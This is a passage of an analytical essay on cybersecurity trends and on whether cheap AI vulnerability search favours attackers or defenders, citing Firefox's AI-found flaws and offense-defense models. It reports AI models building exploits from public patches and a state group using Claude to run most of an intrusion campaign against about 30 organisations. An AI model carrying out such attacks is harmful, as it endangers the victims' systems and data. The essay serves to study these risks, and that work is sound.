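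The change in how criminals deceive people is better evidence. Email phishing fell from 14 to 6 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, while phishing by telephone rose to 11 per cent. The callers pose as the IT department, or persuade the help desk to reset somebody's password. One gang, Silent Ransom, sent people posing as IT staff into law firms to copy files from the computers. In Herley's terms these attacks do not scale, because each victim takes up a criminal's time, and a visit in person adds a risk of arrest. Criminals would be unlikely to go to this trouble if mass email worked as well.

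People are still easy to exploit. Healey and Jain reported that breaches that depended on somebody's mistake had fallen by about a quarter, but in Verizon's latest figures people played a part in 62 per cent of breaches, up from 60.

### Better software, longer queues

The evidence that software has improved comes largely from companies that look for flaws on behalf of customers. Veracode scans applications for the kinds of flaw on a widely used list of the ten most serious risks. The share of applications with none of these flaws rose slowly from 23 per cent in 2010 to 32 per cent in 2020, then quickly to 52 per cent in 2025. Google's success in removing memory errors from Android is further evidence of improvement.

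Attackers may barely notice an improvement of this size. If a company runs five applications, and each has a 32 per cent chance of being free of such flaws, the chance that at least one has a flaw is

1 − 0.32⁵ ≈ 99.7%.

If each of five applications has a 52 per cent chance of being free of flaws that might let an intruder in, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is still 96.2 per cent. This treats the five as independent, although a company that writes one careful program will probably write others. The average application has become much safer, but an intruder who needs only one way in will usually still find a flaw to try.

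Cobalt sells penetration tests, a service much like a red team's. It found that the share of its testers' findings that were serious fell from 20 to 11 per cent. The share could fall that much without any drop in serious flaws if testers recorded more minor ones, since 20 serious flaws are 20 per cent of 100 findings but 11 per cent of 182. The time Cobalt's customers took to fix a serious flaw is easier to interpret. The median fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024.

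Healey and Jain used faster patching to explain why attackers now exploit new flaws so quickly. If owners patch within weeks, an attacker who waits two months will find few targets left. But attackers would also speed up if they had simply become better at writing exploits, and the latest figures fit that explanation better. Kutscher reports that the average time to exploitation has fallen to about minus seven days, a week before the patch. The average can be negative only because it includes zero-days, so more use of zero-days would lower it even if attackers took as long as ever to exploit patched flaws. Meanwhile, Verizon found that owners had become slower to fix flaws on the American government's list of those that attackers are known to use. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share that owners fixed completely fell from 38 to 26 per cent.

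Owners were not necessarily less diligent, because the typical organisation had 50 per cent more of these flaws to deal with than the year before. It would have fixed 38 of every 100 flaws in the earlier year and 39 of the 150 that replaced them. This calculation is rough, because it applies an overall rate to a typical organisation, but it suggests that defenders did about as much work as before while the backlog grew. Verizon's figures end in November 2025, before AI tools began to lengthen the backlog much further.

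### What the criminals earn

Most ransom payments leave a public record, which is unusual for crime. Victims normally pay in cryptocurrency, whose transactions anyone can see, though somebody has to work out which accounts belong to criminals. Chainalysis, a company that does this, estimates in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* that gangs received $820 million in 2025, 8 per cent less than the $892 million of 2024.

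Later revisions will probably erase that fall. A year earlier, Chainalysis had put the 2024 total at $813 million, and it raised that by almost 10 per cent, to $892 million, as it identified more payments. If the 2025 figure grows in the same proportion, it will reach $900 million, slightly more than in 2024. The revision also reduces the 35 per cent fall that Healey and Jain quoted for 2024 to 29 per cent, since their figure implies a 2023 total of about $1.25 billion. That is still a substantial fall, but it has not continued.

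Victims seem to have become less willing to pay. Chainalysis puts the share who paid at 78.9 per cent in 2022, 72.2 per cent in 2023, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The last drop may be overstated. Gangs claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025, but some gangs were reposting old victims or claiming each other's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* also notes that Chainalysis expects to identify more of the year's payments.

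Other sources give different payment rates, mainly because they cover different victims. In Verizon's data, 31 per cent paid. Coveware saw a record low among its clients in the second quarter of 2026, with only 15 per cent paying when criminals had stolen data without locking any files. But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, found that 48 per cent of victims with locked files paid, close to the average of the past four years. Victims who cannot open their files have a stronger reason to pay than those who only fear embarrassment.

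The share of victims who pay can fall without criminals earning less. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) follows Cl0p, a gang that uses zero-days in file-transfer programs to steal data from many companies at once. In March 2023 the gang hit 100–150 organisations, and nearly 20 per cent of them paid. A few months later it hit 2,000–3,000, and about 2.5 per cent paid. The number of payers therefore rose from 20–30 to 50–75.

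The size of a typical payment is no clearer. The median rose by 368 per cent to nearly $60,000 in 2025 according to Chainalysis, fell from $150,000 to $139,875 according to Verizon, and halved to $150,000 in Coveware's latest quarter. Coveware's figures for that quarter can be quoted accurately to argue that ransoms were rising or falling, because its average payment rose by 176 per cent to $1.88 million. That rise was largely due to a few law firms that paid enormous sums to keep their clients' secrets.

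Refusing to pay also doesn't mean that a victim kept the criminals out. Better backups help victims refuse, but so does distrust of the gangs. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found stolen data that the gang had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware thinks victims have learned how little a payment buys. In Sophos' survey, meanwhile, attackers locked files in 56 per cent of attacks, up from 50 per cent the year before.

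### More incidents and larger losses

The figures on harm that most trouble Healey and Jain come from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025). It counts incidents that became public, which rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. Cyentia estimates that a typical firm's chance of having at least one such incident in a year rose from 2.5 to 9.3 per cent. The 2026 edition does not extend the series because it examines only the most costly 5 per cent of incidents.

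The trend is more believable than the estimate that a typical firm has a 9.3 per cent chance of an incident each year. At that rate, 3,000 incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year, would account for only about 129,000 firms, and the United States alone has millions. Either the model allows for many incidents that never became public, or its "typical" firm is typical only of the kind that appears in such records. Coalition's claims rate of 1.54 per cent is a better guide for an ordinary insured business because it is based on a full count of customers.

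Cyentia's figures on losses need similar care. The median rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) offers a check, because it uses nearly 70,000 claims that American insurers pooled, about 38,000 of which led to a payment. The median loss in these claims rose from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, an increase of 80 per cent. Prices rose by 23 per cent over the same period, so the real increase was

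1.80 / 1.23 ≈ 1.46, or 46 per cent.

The insurers' figures also show that incidents have become more expensive, but at a slower pace. Before adjusting for inflation, their median grew by about 12 per cent a year, compared with about 19 per cent a year for Cyentia's since 2008. Cyentia's median is around 27 times the insurers'. A loss usually becomes public because it was big enough to cause a lawsuit or appear in a company's accounts, while insurers also see smaller losses. But the insurance study leaves out claims that did not exceed the customer's excess and any costs that the policies did not cover.

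A third figure, the average cost of a breach, gets most of the publicity. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts it at $4.99 million, a record and up 12 per cent. The sample was 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, according to IBM's press release (IBM, 2026). A few disasters can raise an average a lot, so it is a poor guide to the ordinary case. Verizon's team says that its own average would also run to seven figures, and that it is withholding the number so that language models will not spread it.

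The FBI's totals are larger still, but they include a lot of fraud that involved no break-in. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion in 2025, and complaints rose by 17 per cent to just over a million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that fraud accounted for almost 85 per cent of the losses. The FBI received about 3,600 complaints about ransomware, with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. Security Point Break (2026) reports the FBI's warning that the ransomware loss figure is too low, since many victims leave out the cost of lost business and repairs.

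These omitted costs can be far larger than any ransom. An attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). That is three times what Chainalysis estimates all ransomware gangs received that year.

Healey and Jain also found that no country or American state declared an emergency over a cyber incident before 2015. A growing number have done so since, though most of the declarations concerned a single attack, on the Colonial fuel pipeline. The credit-rating agency Moody's has recorded more companies whose credit suffered after an incident. Only one of Healey and Jain's measures of harm, insurers' payouts for catastrophes, was clearly improving, and catastrophes are so rare that a few good years prove very little.

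### Large firms and small ones

The most informative result in Cyentia's study may be that the trend differs by company size, which the averages obscure. For companies with revenue above $100 billion, the yearly chance of an incident has fallen by a third since 2008 (the study's summary says by half). For those below $100 million, it has more than doubled. The largest companies are still much more likely to have an incident in any given year, but the gap has narrowed.

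Cyentia says its data cannot explain this, but it offers some guesses. Large companies have bigger security budgets and stricter regulators, while criminals may have moved towards attacking large numbers of easy targets. Sophos' survey fits the first guess. Organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped 46 per cent of attacks before the criminals could lock files or demand money, while those with 100 to 250 stopped 34 per cent.

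Small firms also lose more in proportion to their size. In the insurers' claims, the median loss was about $38,000 for businesses with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. But at the 97.5th percentile, losses exceeded 7 per cent of annual revenue for the small businesses and were at most 2 per cent for larger ones. For a bakery with sales of $1 million and a profit of $50,000, a loss of 7 per cent of revenue would exceed a year's profit.

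### Why harm can grow while defence improves

Some of the growth in incidents comes from increased reporting. Cyentia attributes part of the early rise to new laws that made companies disclose breaches. But for reporting to explain all the growth, the share of incidents made public would need to have risen 6.5 times, for example from 10 to 65 per cent. That is hard to believe, because even in 2022 only a fifth of the Hive gang's victims told the police. Disclosure laws also cannot explain why insurers pay more per claim.

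Better reporting should have changed the figures least for the largest companies, because journalists, regulators and shareholders were already watching them closely in 2008. The rate for these companies fell, but few companies have revenue above $100 billion, so a handful of incidents can change it substantially. The doubling among small firms is more doubtful, since many of their incidents would once have gone unnoticed.

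People also depend on computers much more than they did. Suppose that a company had ten connected systems in 2008, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year. Its overall chance was

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Now it has 60 systems, each twice as safe:

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%.

Every system has improved, but the company is nearly three times as likely to have an incident. Healey and Jain make a similar point with carbon dioxide emissions, which rose with economic growth until some countries learned to grow while polluting less. They hope incidents will one day fall even as the number of connected devices rises.

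Recent figures support this explanation, particularly for the size of losses. The share of breaches that involved a supplier or another outside company rose from 30 to 48 per cent in Verizon's latest report. In the insurance claims, lost business made up 32 per cent of the known types of loss in 2024, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Attacks on software that many companies share were 2 per cent of claims, but their median loss was three times the overall median, and the largest loss exceeded $100 million. Nobody has a good count of incidents per connected system, which would show directly whether defenders are improving faster than dependence is growing.

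Healey and Jain's own explanation is natural selection. As defenders raise the cost of attacking, the weakest criminals give up, leaving "fewer but fiercer predators". If they are right, we should see gangs merging, small gangs going out of business, and less trust between gangs.

The ransomware trade has gone the other way, towards more gangs with lower starting costs rather than fewer but fiercer ones. Chainalysis cites a count of as many as 85 active groups, with small independent gangs replacing a few dominant ones. The consultancy S-RM, which handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, also saw the trade expanding and splitting up, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 at the start of 2023 to $439 three years later, so newcomers can start more cheaply. Gangs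 also install each other's tools within seconds of a break-in, so they do not appear to distrust one another. Police raids on the biggest gangs may have caused some of the splitting, so the splitting does not prove that the raids failed.

Something similar is happening in espionage. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to governments' traditional spying groups. Governments that could not find such flaws themselves can now buy tools that exploit them.

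### Who does the counting?

Almost all the evidence that defence is improving comes from companies that sell it. Mandiant, Veracode and Cobalt each describe their own customers, who have at least decided to spend money on security. Firms that cannot afford a penetration test do not appear in Cobalt's figures. Veracode also has a strong incentive to show that software improves when people scan it.

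The evidence of growing harm comes from a somewhat wider range of sources. The insurers in Verizon's claims study paid the losses, and they need accurate figures to set their prices. Cyentia works from public records, and the American government's cybersecurity agency sponsored its study. The FBI has nothing to sell, though its figures mostly cover fraud. Declarations of emergency are public, so anyone can count them. The payments Chainalysis tracks are also public, but its method of linking them to criminals is part of its business.

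Healey and Jain rely on different sources confirming each other, which works only if the sources are independent. But Google's count of zero-days and Mandiant's detection times come from the same company. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including firms that investigate break-ins, and calls the result "a sample of convenience". Its trends may change when the contributors do. Healey argues that the direction of a curve matters more than the exact numbers. That is true if the errors stay the same from year to year, but if the share of incidents that become public doubles, the direction can be wrong too.

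The Columbia project planned to follow its first framework with a fuller catalogue of measures and then an annual report setting targets, such as cutting the average detection time worldwide to less than 24 hours. Healey also wants Congress to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. He estimated that proper measurement would cost perhaps several million dollars, while defenders spend hundreds of billions a year without knowing how much of that spending works.

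## Does cheap AI search for flaws help defenders or attackers more?

Most of the figures that Healey and Jain collected come from years when finding a flaw in a well-tested program took a skilled person weeks or months. AI systems can now do much of this work in hours, and both attackers and defenders can use them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that when both sides increase their efforts in the same proportion, attackers gain at first and defenders gain in the end.

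### When both sides search harder

Their model of zero-days is simple enough to work through by hand. A system contains N vulnerabilities, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is, on average,

A × (N − D) / N,

as long as neither side spends more than N.

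If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker holds 0.9 zero-days on average, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

Defenders in the middle of this range get the worst value for their money. An attacker has to spend 1.1 units to expect one zero-day against a defender who spends one unit, only two units against a defender who spends five, and ten units against a defender who spends nine.

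Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall that covers half the border does little good because the enemy goes around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. The German army went around France's Maginot Line in this way in 1940. France had left the gap partly because of the cost of extending the line.

Some contests never reach the stage that favours defence. If a warship fires two missiles at each incoming one, and each has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, an average of 4 per cent of the incoming missiles get through. That is 0.4 missiles if the enemy fires ten and four if it fires 100. The ship cannot fill the sky with missiles, so the attacker gains however much both sides spend. Phishing may work the same way, since a filter that stops 99 per cent of malicious emails lets through ten times as many when criminals send ten times as many. Flaws in a program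 are different because a fix removes each one permanently.

Ross Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian produces the same curve as the ten flaws, with more realistic numbers. Let AI multiply both men's hours by k. Paddy, the attacker, then has 1,000 × k hours a year and Brian has 10 million × k, and the number of bugs that Paddy holds and Brian has not fixed is, on average,

1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−0.000001k)) × e^(−0.01k).

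| k | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs that Brian finds | Paddy's unfixed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

When k goes from 1 to 10, Paddy finds ten times as many bugs, while Brian still misses nine in ten of them. Paddy does best at k = 100, when Brian's hours equal the average time it takes to find a given bug. After that Brian gains quickly, but Paddy remains better off than before AI until k reaches about 650.

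The peak is lower and comes earlier if the defender was already searching hard. If Brian had started with 100 million hours instead of 10 million, Paddy would do best at k = 10, with fewer than four bugs. Cheap search should therefore help the makers of well-tested programs sooner than the makers of neglected ones.

### What the model assumes

The last row of the table applies only if every owner gets each fix instantly, programmers add no new bugs, and both sides have the same AI at the same time.

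Unequal access can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Paddy can expect to hold 99 unfixed bugs if only his hours grow a hundredfold, but 0.37 if only Brian's do. AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their most capable models to selected organisations at first. But the head start is short. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the restricted models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run.

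If programmers keep adding bugs, the defender still wins, but by less. Suppose they add 10,000 a year and k is 1,000. Brian now takes about five weeks, on average, to find a given bug, so around 1,000 of the new ones are in the program at any time. Paddy will find about one of these a year, as many as he found before AI. But he will lose it after about five weeks, whereas in the original example he could have kept it for a century.

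AI also lets people write far more software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects much of it to serve a single person or organisation, which makes it harder to attack because outsiders cannot study the code. He also expects a lot of it to stay on networks for a long time, perhaps with nobody looking for its flaws.

The model understates defenders' prospects in one respect, because it treats attackers' and defenders' searches as independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that two sides using automated tools might find more of the same bugs than human searchers do, which would favour defence. The duplicate reports that annoyed Linux's developers suggest that they were right. Among human searchers, the overlap can be tiny. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes an earlier model in which attackers' and defenders' discoveries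 overlapped by 9 per cent in young software and 0.8 per cent in mature software. At 0.8 per cent, a company would have to buy 125 bugs to remove one that an attacker held. The article concludes that paying for better search tools would reduce attackers' supplies much faster than paying for individual bugs.

### Four hundred fixes in a month

Firefox was one of the first large programs on which defenders tried such a tool at full scale. In early 2026 Anthropic searched the browser with its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 reports in two weeks. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). An early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 security flaws, which Mozilla fixed in a single release in April.

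Including flaws from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 that month, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws that Mythos found as highly severe, meaning an attacker might exploit them when somebody simply visits a malicious page. One of the bugs Mozilla described was 20 years old.

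The flaws left Firefox's users less exposed than one might assume from these numbers. Mozilla's engineers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said the browser's existing layers of defence had blocked many of the AI system's attempted attacks.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It says that automated tests used to miss some kinds of flaw that skilled people could find by reading the code. An attacker could pay such a person for months to find just one. Mozilla had accepted that it could not find them all, and tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with enormous budgets could afford them. According to Mozilla, the AI model Mythos found every kind of flaw that skilled people find, so a defender can now search for all of them cheaply. Mythos found no flaw that the best human researchers could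 not have found, so Mozilla doubts that later models will reveal entirely new kinds. It concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

A footnote adds the caveat that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding their flaws may grow at least as fast as the search improves. Mozilla considers it essential that people can still understand the code of critical software such as browsers.

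The defects are finite, but that proves little, because Paddy's million bugs were finite too and Brian still lost. The effect of more searching depends on how far the search has already gone. More searching by both sides helps the attacker when the defender has found 10 per cent of the flaws, but not when the defender has found 99 per cent.

### Are the discoveries drying up?

If the search in April had found nearly everything, later searches should have found very little. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since found 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Unless programmers added some of the 81 after April, Mythos had found at most 271 of 352 flaws, or 77 per cent. On Brian's curve, 77 per cent is past the peak but a long way from the end, and a third model might find more flaws and lower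 the figure further.

The monthly totals cannot settle the question. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 security fixes in one release at the end of October, which looks like a very large number by the standards of 2025. But Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many of the memory flaws it found itself under a single notice and now publishes one notice for each, which makes the recent figures look worse than the old ones. Since September it has also released new versions more often, which makes each release look better by spreading the same number of fixes over more releases.

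Firefox's engineers now spend 27 per cent of their effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google's Chrome browser had a record 429 fixes in June. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts only the effort of finding flaws, which was the scarce resource when they wrote. AI has made flaws easy to find, so a growing share of the work is checking the reports and changing the code.

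Fixing the flaws that AI finds is hardest for small projects. A single hobbyist, who goes by pancake, maintains more than a million lines of code in radare2, a free tool for examining programs. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) recalls fixing all the bugs that OpenAI's tools found early in the year. In October Anthropic began offering such projects a free scanning service. About two weeks after pancake applied, 372 new reports arrived, and pancake spotted no false ones. The project's rules call for a fix within 24 hours, but if each report takes an hour to check, fix and publish, all 372 will take more than nine 40-hour weeks.

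In both Firefox and radare2, a second company's model found many flaws after the developers had fixed the ones the first company's model found. A clean result from one tool is therefore weak evidence that a program has no flaws left, and an attacker who uses a different model from the defender's may still find some.

The best sign that flaws can run out comes from curl, a file-transfer program. A Mythos search of its code reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. But several AI tools had already searched the code, and the maintainers had fixed the flaws those tools found, so this result is what we would expect if few flaws remained. Curl is much smaller than Firefox and one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so it shows what defenders can achieve but is not typical.

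### Was Mythos really a leap?

Curl's result also encouraged people who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and treated finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it as separate skills.

The evidence on exploits was clear. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead of it. Claims that the two models were equal relied on an earlier, weaker version of Mythos or on tests in which both models scored close to the maximum.

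The gain in finding flaws was much less certain. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use to organisations that would search important software. People were therefore searching much harder and with a better tool, and nobody can tell from the totals how much each contributed. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

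Epoch concluded that Mythos was about as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Mythos's practical advantage over them was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

Better exploit-building by AI helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use the exploits against anyone who has not installed the fix. Defenders do not need an exploit to fix a flaw, but a working one proves that the flaw is real, which saves them work on every report. False reports had been taking up a great deal of maintainers' time.

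How well Mythos would do against an alert defender is still uncertain. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on two simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long series of steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. According to Epoch, Mythos completed the whole attack on one of the networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But Tom Quinn reported for Digit that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

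### From a fix to its installation

Neither Brian nor Paddy had to wait for anyone to install anything. In practice, a flaw goes through five steps, which Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) lists for Chrome: somebody finds the flaw, judges how serious it is, fixes it and releases an update, and then the user restarts the browser. Google's engineers used AI to find a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years, and AI can also speed up judging and fixing flaws, but it does much less to get people to restart their browsers.

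Each fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the release that contains it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested what an attacker could do with these early fixes using GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The model developed a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between mid-September and late October. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, although preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000.

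For comparison, Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 figure of about three weeks for human specialists to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, non-public flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Chrome failed.

Both browsers now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. Keeping the source code secret might not help for long either, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out from the compiled program what a Windows update fixed.

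Sometimes an attacker can find an exploit without seeing the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one before the public patch, from only a rough idea of the flaw. Open-source projects have usually told a few trusted people about a serious flaw before announcing it, so that those people can prepare. That practice becomes riskier if any rumour of a flaw is enough to find an exploit.

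The second part of the delay, from release to installation, is much longer for many companies. In Verizon's latest figures, the median time to completely fix a flaw that attackers are known to use was 43 days. If an owner took 43 days to install every fix for a program with Firefox's record, about 30 flaws would be public but still unfixed on the owner's machine at any time at the 2025 rate of 21.5 fixes a month, and about 600 at April's rate of 423. To get back to 30 at April's rate, the owner would have to install each fix in about two days.

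All 600 flaws existed before anyone published a fix, and attackers will probably use only a few of them. A single update can also contain hundreds of fixes, so installing 423 need not take an owner much longer than installing 20. But when an owner is slow to update, attackers now have far more known flaws to choose from and can turn one into an exploit with far less effort.

### Who can let AI act on its own?

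Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI will help attackers more for now, for the same reasons he considers defence political. AI tools work best with a clear signal of success, which defenders often lack, and a person has to weigh any defensive action that might shut down a live system. According to Martin, Chismon wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

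He advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and to consider how far an automated action would reach, how much harm it could do and whether anyone could reverse it. His agency is building its own AI defences for government networks and essential services, but he says nobody has yet solved the problem of making such systems safe enough to act alone. Until then, he wants organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way".

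Chismon's argument applies much better to people who run computers than to people who write software. Mozilla's engineers can test a fix on a copy of the browser, where a failed attempt harms nobody. If the page that used to trigger the flaw no longer does, and the rest of the browser still works, they can tell nearly as clearly as an attacker can whether they have succeeded. A company that wants AI to change the settings of its live payroll system has no equivalent test. Mozilla's optimism is therefore compatible with Chismon's pessimism, because Mozilla is mainly discussing finding and fixing flaws in code, while Chismon is mainly discussing the later work of changing live systems.

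The large number of fixes may even make the last step harder. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the huge number of flaws AI has uncovered could lead to more outages if companies handle them badly, 何 reports. A hospital that has had trouble with a hasty update has good reason to delay the next one.

Murphy and Stone object to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to most companies, because it assumes that defenders increase their efforts along with attackers. Google can do this because it has the staff and a strong reason to try. Murphy and Stone call such companies "leading-edge" and contrast them with "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software with too few people and usually spend more on security only after an attack. In the British government survey they cite, only 40 per cent of businesses used a second login step and only 19 per cent had trained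 any staff in security in the past year.

The calculation in which only Paddy's hours grow is the one that applies to these companies. Murphy and Stone argue that even catching up with today's best defenders would not be enough, because attackers will develop exploits sooner than they do now. Trailing-edge companies do benefit from their suppliers' work, for example when an employee's phone updates itself. But many also depend on programs that their own staff wrote years ago, which Google and Mozilla will not search for flaws.

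### What has happened since April

In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Software makers then released patches at record rates, but by late September, according to Martin, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws fits this. In the first half of 2026 it found the first evidence of attacks on 495 vulnerabilities, about 12 per cent above the half-year average for 2025, when it added 884 in total. By comparison, the number of Firefox fixes had risen almost twentyfold in April. VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June, though.

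*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a month that people nicknamed "Black October", when critical flaws in PHP, the software platform GitLab and other popular tools became public in quick succession. Reports of hacks increased, specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Lambert gives no count of attacks and notes that thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before AI could help with them. October is therefore good evidence that the number of known flaws surged, but weaker evidence that successful attacks did.

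Attacks in which AI does most of the work had begun before Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report treats partly autonomous attacks by states as having happened, whereas the previous year's edition discussed the danger largely as hypothetical.

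### Safety or delay?

Some people had expected much worse. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that such predictions had proved wrong, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, anybody had been able to download it for over a month, and little had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. By the end of October he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" might have been the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

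We can infer little from the quiet between April and August about what attackers will do with such models, because most attackers did not yet have one. That leaves about a month of evidence before Martin's report in late September, and many attacks from that month would not have come to light by then. Mandiant found that spies went undetected for a median of 122 days, so if spies had used the new model to break in on 15 August, about half of those break-ins would still be undiscovered in mid-December. Ransomware victims find out much sooner, but gangs still need time to change methods that already make money.

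The lack of a rise in attacks by September is good evidence against an immediate disaster, but very weak evidence that AI-assisted attacks will remain rare. Suppose one forecaster expects a wave of attacks within a month of such a model's release and gives a quiet month a 10 per cent chance. A second expects a large rise over a year and gives a quiet month 90 per cent, while a third expects no rise and gives it 95 per cent. A quiet month should then greatly reduce anyone's confidence in the first forecaster, but it barely helps to decide between the other two, who both thought it very likely.

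A delay still helps defenders who are searching. If Brian has 1,000 times his original hours for six months before Paddy gets any help, he finds 99.3 per cent of the bugs in that time, compared with only 39 per cent if he has 100 times his original hours. But owners who have not installed the patches by the time Paddy gets his AI remain exposed to those bugs, and Paddy can find them by reading the patches.

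## How far do lessons from computer security apply to advanced AI?

Paddy's AI is a tool that does what Paddy asks. Some researchers worry more about AI systems that might one day act against the people who run them. They call making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend "alignment", and several have argued that people working on it should take their methods, and much of their pessimism, from computer security. Others think the comparison is misleading.

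### Fewer assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, argued for applying lessons from computer security to it in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security specialist and a philanthropist. The specialist describes a program that takes in a kilobyte at a time, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of those make the program misbehave, a random input has a one in 10^2,300 chance of causing a failure, and even a billion random inputs a second would not produce one before the end of the universe. But somebody who understands the program may find a bad input quickly.

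Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the search itself, whether or not the searcher is hostile, because any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes can reach states that the designer never imagined. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the difficulty of designing an AI system cleverer than its designers with that of designing a cipher that clever opponents will attack.

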